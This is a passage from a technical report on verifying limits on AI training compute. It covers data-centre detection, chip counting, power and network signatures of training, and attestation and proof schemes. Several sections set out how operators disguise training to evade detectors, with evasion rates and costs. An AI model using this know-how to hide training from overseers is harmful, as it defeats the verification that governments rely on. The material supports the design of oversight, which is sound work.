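| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 | 38,000 | 54 MW | 39 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 191,000 | 270 MW | 8 |
| 2026 frontier, if the trend held | 2.5 × 10^27 | 956,000 | 1.3 GW | 1.6 |

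Frontier training runs leave almost no spare computing capacity for overhead. A run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would fit in Colossus 2 with an enclave overhead factor of 1.13 but not with a factor of 3. Runs at the lower thresholds leave much more room. At the lowest overhead estimate for multiparty computation, a factor of about 140, the largest sites could handle a run at the EU threshold, but including key delivery raises the factor to about 830 and the run would no longer fit. For a language model, traffic between the parties would probably be a tighter limit than computing capacity.

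At the treaty limit of 10^24, a 1,000-fold overhead would require 380,000 H100s and 535 MW. A wealthy developer could in principle assemble that, but it would need one of the world's largest data centres to train a model that 380 H100s could train unprotected. A site that large would attract an inspector's attention whatever it was used for. Homomorphic encryption would require 5 million H100s even at the lowest published estimate of its overhead, about 13,000-fold.

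These figures will change as data centres grow. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, a 10^26 run with an overhead of 1,000 would fit into the largest site in about mid-2029. Known construction plans imply slower growth. The largest site expected by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, which would raise the largest overhead at which a 10^26 run would fit from 39 to 97. A fixed threshold therefore becomes easier to cross under encryption every year, but one that rose with the frontier would not, because frontier training runs have been growing faster than the largest sites.

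Custom processors for encrypted arithmetic would not appear in counts of AI chips, and Epoch AI's sales figures cover only the main AI chip designers. An overseer worried about encrypted training would also have to track orders for these processors.

### Finding large sites from outside

Anyone with a modest budget can now find and measure large data centres. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and its earlier records, then searches satellite images for the site. Its researchers look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, diesel backup generators lined up along the buildings, and an electrical substation. Together these distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

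After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the area and found a large stretch of newly cleared land. They matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, an overseer could learn of it long before its chips start running.

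Estimating a site's power takes sharper images, in which the researchers can count the fans on each cooling unit:

computing power (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building showed almost the same figure. But the same method gave 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, far too much for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. About 80 per cent of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

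Permits often provide better information about plans. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. It may also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. But plans change, some local governments put nothing online, and practice varies even more between countries. Backup generator capacity used to indicate a site's peak demand fairly well, but at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly cover only part of it.

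Grid connections are another source of information. Large data centres nearly always end up connected to the grid, and grid operators sometimes announce large new customers, as MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, did in 2024. But some sites start on their own gas turbines, so an overseer who watched only the grid might notice them late. In China, operators often put the substation inside a building. A connection's capacity also isn't the same as the power a site uses.

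Each source has different weaknesses, so an overseer should combine them. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity per building at OpenAI's Abilene site, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and knowledge of the available chips to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 170 MW of power for computing. It estimates that the site's chips match 81,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 run in about six weeks. Huawei's chips use roughly three times as much power for the same work as those at Colossus 2, so a developer limited to them would leave a larger footprint.

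Countries can monitor each other from outside without consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups ten ways of catching unauthorised training and data centres by the access they require. It uses the arms control term "national technical means" for those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed such monitoring and forbade the parties from interfering with it, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. An AI agreement could include the same terms.

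Outside observation rarely reveals who is using the chips or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and the contracts for a site are often secret. One site may also serve many customers and run thousands of separate jobs. Finding a large data centre therefore gives an overseer reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone is training a model there.

### Counting chips

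Sales records track chips instead of buildings. Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from company revenue, prices, analysts' figures and occasional disclosures. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed more, and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips. Its 90 per cent confidence ranges typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

That is accurate enough to rule out a run that needs 38 million chips, but not to detect that 38,000 are missing. An unprotected run, or one inside enclaves, would use about 38,000 chips, roughly 0.25% of a world stock of 15 million. Chipmakers hold exact sales and delivery records, which a government could demand. These would narrow the error considerably, but they show who bought a chip, not necessarily where it is now.

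At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so an overseer with access to their inventories could account for most of it. But with a total stock equivalent to 15 million H100s, the remaining 29 per cent came to more than 4 million, over a hundred times what the unprotected run needs.

Governments have gaps in their knowledge too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer scheme, or something like it, to enforce its existing policies and see how buyers get around them. The article expresses hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute.

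*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that a treaty rely mainly on tracking chips and only secondarily on searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow the chips from the factory, but a determined state may be able to hide a building. Searching for one large site also works less well if training is spread over many. In the paper's low-technology version, inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This needs no new hardware, but it requires access to the sites and depends on preventing smuggling. The count would miss undeclared chips unless sales records revealed them.

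### Small sites and undeclared chips

Epoch AI's public database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026 (range 30 to 79 per cent). The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and in the United States it generally includes only those that will reach about 100 MW, so much of the rest is presumably in places that nobody is trying to hide. A government with intelligence satellites and legal powers should be able to find more.

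Still, a 10^26 run could use enclaves with low overhead and stay below the 100 MW mark, since it would draw 54 MW unprotected and about 60 MW in those enclaves. If enclaves tripled the size of the run, the site would draw 160 MW and become easier to find. Outside observation is therefore least likely to expose the protection that adds the least overhead.

Reporting rules can have the same gap. President Biden's rescinded executive order also required owners to report the existence and location of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Heim and colleagues warned that this would miss some clusters capable of frontier training. The 38,000 H100s in this calculation peak at about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, so their owner would not have had to report them. At an enclave overhead of 3, the 115,000 chips needed would have exceeded the threshold.

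Very small clusters probably can't be detected. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster with less computing power than eight H100s. That matters for research into better algorithms, because about half of that research in the two models he cites used less hardware than this. It matters much less for frontier training, since eight H100s would need almost 1,200 years to complete a 10^26-operation run even without encryption.

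Between those extremes, an undeclared site of a few tens of megawatts is the hardest case, and overseers would have to rely partly on people reporting it. Building and running a site for 38,000 chips would involve construction crews, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might do so. Scher suggests rewards modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

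## Whether power and network signals reveal training inside protected machines

Power measurements can often reveal whether a data centre is training a model or serving a finished one to users, though the two look much alike from the outside. Training makes thousands of chips work and pause together, and encrypting the data does not change that. In four studies from 2026, detectors recognised well over 90 per cent of undisguised training. They missed more of the disguised runs, but where researchers measured the effect on training, the disguises slowed it or made it need more compute. None of the studies tested chips in confidential mode, so nobody knows how well the detectors would work on secure enclaves.

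### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. Each step consists of a forward pass, a longer backward pass, an exchange of results between the chips, and an update of the weights. Every chip has to finish its share of a step before any can start the next, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains.

Chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute and much less while they wait for each other, so a site's power draw rises and falls with every training step. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a run on 50,000 chips that might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a smaller drop of about 30 per cent, with computing taking 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. *Detection of Synchronized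 AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes power as spiking during communication. The size and direction of the swing probably vary with the hardware and software, but all three papers describe a regular cycle.

In large runs a cycle often takes about a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements on working Nvidia clusters that range from one power swing a second to one every few tens of seconds. These swings are strong enough to show up on the public grid. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the US utility Dominion recorded a swing about every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a grid stability problem. When a developer spreads one run over several campuses, power use at all of them rises and falls together, so meter readings could show that the sites were working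 on the same job.

Encryption hides the data that chips process but not when they process it. Inside an enclave, each chip still computes its share of the work, exchanges results with the others and waits for the slowest. Encrypting the exchange slows it down, so the pause in computation at each step should get longer.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia chips report their power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine readings every second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, during about 1,400 runs. The runs included training, inference, and unrelated work such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They built a random forest, a program that combines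 the votes of hundreds of decision trees, to label each 30-second window as training or not.

The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. When Rahman and Tajdari held back all the data from one GPU model and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 per cent, so a regulator might not need samples from every type of chip.

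The classifier needed data on how the readings changed over time, because a single snapshot would not have been enough to identify training. In a separate test of 286 non-training set-ups, 35 per cent had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised 421 training runs, using 20 families of disguise. They tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data, and on average it still recognised 92.2 per cent of the windows. It recognised 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest disguises, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips, which matters more for frontier runs. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time.

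One argument is that energy use limits what an operator can hide. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running a finished model on it, because training includes a backward pass. An operator cannot avoid using that energy without giving up the training.

Each experiment used at most eight chips in one machine, all made by Nvidia. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the good results on several chips partly to the traffic between them. But their nine readings cover traffic between a chip and its host computer, not traffic over the direct links between chips, so the classifier must have detected the traffic between chips indirectly.

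A more serious weakness is that software on the monitored machine collects the readings. A dishonest operator could make that software report false numbers, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if the hardware protects and signs the readings. They checked the chip's power figures against a cheap smart plug on one desktop computer, and the two agreed closely for ordinary workloads. The plug also picked up extra power that some disguised runs drew outside the GPU, which the chip's readings missed.

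### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that power a single H200, which gave them a signal that the operator's software cannot alter. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million samples a second, of 17 language models in training and in inference and of 25 other workloads. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models it had not seen before.

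The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because inference has no such phase. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip's power briefly dips. The classifier did almost as well on one sample in every 256, so the very fast sampling was largely unnecessary.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three kinds, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised this to 98 per cent or more. The disguises cut training throughput by 28 to 69 per cent, so a 90-day run would take 125 to 290 days.

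This method is hard to use on a large scale. The verifier needs physical access to the machines and has to protect its probes from tampering. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 38,000 H100s, so a verifier would probably have to monitor a random sample of them. Gargiulo and Kulp also haven't tested whether a classifier built on one H200 works on other types of chip.

### A meter for the whole site

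Metering a building would be much easier for a verifier than metering every chip in it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates what such a meter would record, using Ko and Zhu's model of training power. In the simulated data centre, one large training run takes 90 per cent of the power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs take the rest. The paper compares this with the same site running inference in place of the large run.

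Their detector looks for a swing that repeats between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. In real runs the rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the detector uses a technique from sonar to follow the swing as it speeds up or slows down. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately. The tracking detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, even with extreme drift, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of recordings of honest use.

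The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records totals every few minutes would not show the rhythm.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95 per cent of runs at 43 of them. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Because a frontier run lasts for months, they also tested a rule that combines evidence from successive windows. Within a day, it caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. The most effective disguises needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a model to the same quality. A 10^26 run would need 73,000 to 139,000 H100s instead of 38,000, and its total compute would rise well above the threshold that applied to the original run.

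All of these results come from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had no site-meter measurements of inference, so they built that part of the simulation themselves. They also measured the extra compute on a model with only 30 million parameters, and the overhead could be quite different at frontier scale. Until someone meters a real cluster, the study is good evidence that the method can work but weak evidence for the exact rates.

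A meter at the site entrance could also miss an honest developer's training run, because data centres increasingly smooth out large power swings, which can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), smoothing completely removed the training pulses on one very large cluster. EasyRider, a design for rack power supplies, would also expose the grid only to gradual changes in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, so a verifier would need to know what equipment a site has and where it is.

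### Checking the chips against declared work

The three methods so far are meant to detect whether a chip is training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a way to check whether a chip is doing what its operator has declared. The operator lists the permitted work, and the verifier records the chip's current while it does that work. A detector learns from these recordings and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it.

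Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. A detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows containing prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

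The false-alarm figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The detector raised no alarms in the remaining half hour, when the chip was generating text, but that was too short a test to rule out a true rate as high as six false alarms an hour.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left some of the work out, the monitor usually raised alarms almost constantly, which a verifier would notice and could correct. But one flawed set of recordings made it miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarm. A verifier can catch many, but not all, such failures by occasionally running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor reacts. The verifier would also have to supervise the recording and spread it over several days. In one check, recordings from a single session led the detector to flag 29 per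 cent of the same work on other days.

The table gives each study's main result and its result against the hardest disguises.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardest disguises | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% recognised; at least 99.6% on several chips | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with an added rule | 28–69% of throughput |
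| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day | 93–267% more compute |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of prohibited training flagged | Same | Not measured |

### Whether the results carry over to protected machines

Nobody appears to have published a test of workload classification in confidential mode. The likely effect depends on where the signal comes from.

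Enclaves weaken Rahman and Tajdari's method the most. For cloud customers, they assumed that the compute provider controls the host software and can therefore collect trustworthy readings, but in confidential mode the firewall blocks that software. Asad and Grunseid did record power and utilisation on confidential B200s, but a provider would have to get such readings from the customer, who may have something to hide.

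A probe on the power cable avoids this problem because no firewall sits between the cable and the verifier. The signal it is meant to detect should also survive, because the weight update happens inside the GPU, where confidential mode slows computation only slightly. But the signal's details will change because the GPU spends more time waiting.

A classifier would therefore probably need new recordings from confidential chips. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using new recordings from the same type of chip. One flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. If a change of workload can cause such errors, a change to confidential mode might too. Checking against declared work may be easier to adapt, because the verifier can record that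 work in confidential mode from the start.

A site meter should detect confidential training about as well as ordinary training, as long as the search covers the length of the training steps. Confidential mode barely changes the power that GPUs draw and lengthens each step only somewhat. Kimpson and colleagues' detector would cover the 2.4-second confidential steps of Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model, but not the roughly 16-second steps of their dense model, which are longer than any it searches for. A verifier can search for longer steps, but needs longer recordings to do so.

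Homomorphic encryption would slow the rhythm of training far more. Encrypted training repeats the same sequence of operations at every step, so its power use should also repeat. But a full step took about seven minutes for Rho and colleagues' small language model. The classifiers in the four studies use windows of seconds to minutes, which are too short to cover a whole step. The arithmetic is also different, so patterns learned from ordinary training would be of little use.

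Multiparty computation would probably produce a more irregular power pattern, because the chips stop to wait for messages many times within each step. Nobody seems to have measured the power pattern of either technique during training. The lack of measurements matters less here than it does for enclaves, because a frontier run under either technique would need so many chips that a verifier wouldn't have to rely on the power pattern.

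### Volume, timing and pattern of traffic

A provider's switches can record how much encrypted data each server sends, when it sends it, and to which machines. Standard encryption hardly changes message sizes, so the traffic of a confidential training run should look much like that of an ordinary one.

If many servers each held a copy of Asad and Grunseid's dense model, every server would send and receive about 160 GB in each step. With steps of about 16 seconds, the switches would record the same burst from every server at that interval, day and night.

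Inference traffic differs from training traffic because it depends on when users send requests. This difference is only a clue, since a large model may need several servers even for inference, and those servers also exchange data constantly. The verifier could learn more by recording the content of the traffic, but would need the encryption keys or the operator's cooperation.

Multiparty computation would make the traffic much more conspicuous, because a tenant would have to send the messages between separate providers. Even Watson and colleagues' image classifier needed about 7.4 gigabits per second on average, most of its 9.4-gigabit connection. A frontier run would need an estimated 500 terabits per second, enough to fill 1,250 links of 400 gigabits each.

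The pattern would be unusual too. Two providers would see their machines send each other similar volumes of data in many short rounds, without a break for months. Copying files or backing up data can also move large volumes, but mostly in one direction. A provider could ask about this traffic without knowing its content.

Homomorphic encryption needs no second party, so its extra traffic would stay inside the data centre. For a model with 41 billion parameters, encryption would increase the size of each step's weight updates from 82 GB to about 31 TB.

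### False alarms across many sites

A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time can still swamp an inspectorate. Suppose a verifier meters 200 honest sites and uses Kimpson and colleagues' detector, which wrongly flags 1 per cent of five-minute windows. Each day has 288 such windows, so the verifier would get

200 sites × 288 windows × 1% = 576 false flags a day,

or about 210,000 a year. Chip-level monitoring would be worse. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06 per cent per 30-second window, a single honest chip would trigger about 88 false flags a day.

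The rule that combines windows over a day reduces the problem to a manageable size. If the verifier restarts it every morning, the number of false alarms becomes

200 sites × 365 days × 0.1% = 73 a year.

In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest runs set off an alarm, slightly more than the target. That rate would produce about 110 false alarms a year, but because it is based on only three alarms, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 320.

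If one of the 200 sites secretly trained a disguised model for 90 days, the detector would have at least an 87 per cent chance of flagging it on the first day, but the verifier would also receive dozens of false alarms that year. Repeating the test the next day would help to distinguish the disguised run from the false alarms. An honest site that sets off an alarm by chance has only a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so again the next day. Across all 200 sites, an honest site would set off alarms two days in a row about once in 14 years, whereas a disguised run would probably set off the alarm again.

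Repeating the measurement does not help if the false alarm has a lasting cause. Kimpson and colleagues tested non-training loads with a regular cycle, such as an inference service whose requests arrived in waves. Their classifiers labelled at least 97 per cent of these recordings as training. Equipment can also produce rhythms. The power controls of a single A100 caused a swing every two to three seconds, and Dominion once traced a much faster oscillation, which lasted about two hours, to the backup power units in a data centre. A verifier would have to learn each site's usual rhythms before trusting an alarm.

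An alarm should therefore lead to questions rather than penalties. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not prove a violation. An honest site may have a simple explanation, such as a change of workload that the operator forgot to declare.

### What accounting can do when classification fails

If a verifier cannot tell what the chips are doing, it can still calculate the most they could have done. An H100 working non-stop at its peak 16-bit speed performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take at least

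10^25 ÷ (8.5 × 10^19 × 90) ≈ 1,300 chips.

A site or customer with fewer H100s than that cannot have crossed the threshold in that time with 16-bit arithmetic, no matter what program it ran or how well it hid it. With 8-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 650 chips. For the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, both limits are ten times as high.

For larger sites, accounting shows only that a prohibited run was possible. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using measurements on A100 chips, that comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared work needed is a poor way to narrow this down. The measured energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the kind of arithmetic and the numbers involved, so the same electricity use can correspond to very different amounts of computation.

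In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. Further checks, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions, lowered it to 0.059. If the same fraction held for 38,000 H100s over 90 days, the hidden work could still reach about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

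Accounting at a single provider also misses a run that a developer has split among several providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, concluded that cloud providers could probably detect such splitting. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines, which may not be possible in confidential mode.

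## Hardware checks and proofs that could work on protected training

A secure enclave stops a compute provider from reading a training job, but it can also sign a statement about the job that a regulator can check. A developer could use these statements to prove how much computation a run took, or that its data had passed an agreed filter, without showing anyone the model or the data. Chips that support a basic version are already on sale. Researchers have proposed four schemes that would check more or rely less on the chip maker, but all four have unsolved problems. Every approach needs the developer's cooperation and works only for chips that the verifier knows about.

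### An attested training job, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The proof relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. A developer who publishes a hash therefore commits to a file without revealing it. The job could go like this:

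1. The developer and the regulator agree on a counting program, which launches the developer's training code and adds up the operations. They publish its source code, so anyone can calculate its hash.
2. The regulator sends the developer a random number, and the developer starts the program in enclaves on every server in the run. Each server's CPU signs a statement containing the random number and a hash of the software it has loaded. The GPUs sign similar statements about their firmware.
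3. The regulator checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the software hash against the published program. The random number shows that the statements are new.
4. The developer sends in its training code, data and starting weights in encrypted form. The enclaves decrypt them, and the counting program records their hashes.
5. Training runs inside the enclaves, and the counting program updates its total after every step.
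6. At the end, the program signs a short report with the total and the hashes of the data, the starting weights and the finished model. The model itself leaves in encrypted form, and only the developer has the key.

The regulator learns a total and a few hashes. The program could also prove something about the data by passing every document through a public filter before training and reporting how many the filter flagged. If investigators later obtained a copy of a dataset, they could hash it and check whether the result matched a hash in the report.

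The counting program needs a reliable way to count operations, because counts from the developer's own code might be inaccurate. It could report the upper bound from compute accounting, but at 34 per cent utilisation that bound would be about three times the true total, so a developer just under the threshold would want a more exact count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has built-in counters for floating-point operations. Confidential mode switches off performance counters, so Nvidia would have to let an approved program read them.

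Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips that sign the statements in steps 2 and 3. Nobody appears to have published an attested compute total for a frontier run.

A signed report also covers only the chips that took part in the reported run, so a developer could report a compliant run and carry out a prohibited one on other chips. The regulator would need a complete list of the developer's chips and reports that account for all of those chips' time.

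### Saved snapshots and re-run checks

An attested report is only as reliable as the enclave that signed it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme that also leaves evidence for inspectors to examine later. At random moments, a chip's firmware would briefly pause the work, hash the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and store the hash where the owner cannot change it. The developer would keep the weights and a transcript of the run, which would contain the training data in order, the settings, and regular checkpoints (copies of all the weights at one moment).

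Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to supply the transcript of a training run that produced exactly the hashed weights at some point. The training data and settings almost completely determine the weights, so a false transcript that matches the hash should be very hard to construct.

Inspectors would repeat only a few short segments of the training run, because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original and small hardware differences would make the two runs drift apart. For each segment, they would start from one checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the next and check that the result is close to the recorded one. They would do this on a trusted cluster, an isolated set of chips that both sides accept, and would learn only whether the run passed. Programs on the same cluster could then check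 the run's total compute, the content of its data or the finished model's benchmark scores.

One snapshot from a prohibited run is enough to expose it, so inspectors can examine a small share of the chips. For a run that lasts one inspection period, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − F × q)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, F is the share of the operator's chips that took part, and q is the chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot during the period.

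Consider an operator with a million H100s and a 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP. At the peak speed Shavit assumes, the run needs at least 38,600 chips, so F is 0.0386. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will have saved at least one by the end. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors need

log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.0386 × 0.95) ≈ 62 chips a month.

Snapshots from before the run reached the legal limit don't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped training at that point. The 62 inspections would therefore catch a run that continued for another 10^26 FLOP past the limit. To catch it sooner, a verifier would have to inspect more chips.

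Smaller runs are harder to find. Shavit estimated that if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

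The main unsolved problem is forgery. Researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of the re-run check, and Shavit left a secure version to future work. Requiring developers to commit to a transcript before they know which tests the inspectors will use makes forgery harder. Shavit would also require every run to start from random weights produced by a known generator, so that a developer could not report one long run as several short ones. Developers could also publish hashes of the data and settings before training, but not for reinforcement learning, which generates its data during the run.

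Firmware also has no simple way to distinguish neural network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, Shavit would exempt some chips from the scheme, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Snapshots help inspectors find a prohibited run after it has happened, but *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that could stop one. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor. All data entering or leaving the chip goes through this processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and permanently disables the chip.

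The secure processor could limit a training run by tracking the computation and stopping it at an agreed number of FLOP. It could also sign a claim about the run, for example that the developer did not use a certain type of data. Petrie and colleagues want the owner to be able to review anything the device sends out, and they expect the device to work even in a data centre with no outside connection.

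Several parties would have to sign each change to the rules, so no government could impose one alone. Chips might have to install an update every three months or so to keep working. This requirement could let the signatories tighten the rules indefinitely, so Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return at any time to a basic set of rules, such as a cap on cluster size.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work but unsure how secure it could be. They described a prototype that was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering at the third of four readiness levels, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also warns that a single secure processor creates a single point of failure, and that published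 work has not addressed how much passing all of a chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip down.

A cheaper option is to read the chip's existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. This approach might be good enough for domestic rules if compute providers cooperate.

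### Network taps and a sealed facility

Snapshots and FlexHEG need security features that many installed chips lack, but a verifier can add network taps to an existing data centre. In one design, an optical splitter copies the light in each network cable to a simple device, which hashes the traffic and gives the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic, or enough information to recreate it.

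The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator loads the matching traffic, and the code and data that produced it, into a sealed facility inside the data centre. Computers there repeat the declared work and compare the result with the recorded traffic. Only a verdict in an agreed format leaves the facility. A match shows that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The operator cannot predict which hashes the verifier will pick, so it has to be ready to explain all the hashed traffic.

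Like a provider's switches, taps miss traffic between GPUs in the same server, but a frontier run cannot avoid the network between servers.

Confidential servers normally encrypt their traffic with temporary keys, so repeating the work gives the same data but different encrypted bytes, and the hashes won't match. To allow the comparison, the customer's software would have to save those keys and release them to the sealed facility.

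The splitters are simple, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) lists two other parts that nobody has yet supplied: an open-hardware tap that can keep up with the network at full speed, and a standard way to match data on the cable to the values in the training program.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. With one, a developer could prove a fact about a run without opening its records even in a sealed facility. The difficulty is the computation needed to produce the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues collected these results from existing systems:

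| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One inference | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One inference pass | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds on an A100 |

Proving a million training steps at 250 seconds each would take one A100 about eight years, and the steps in a frontier run are far larger. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a whole training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. These proof systems also convert the model to exact arithmetic first, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the GPUs performed.

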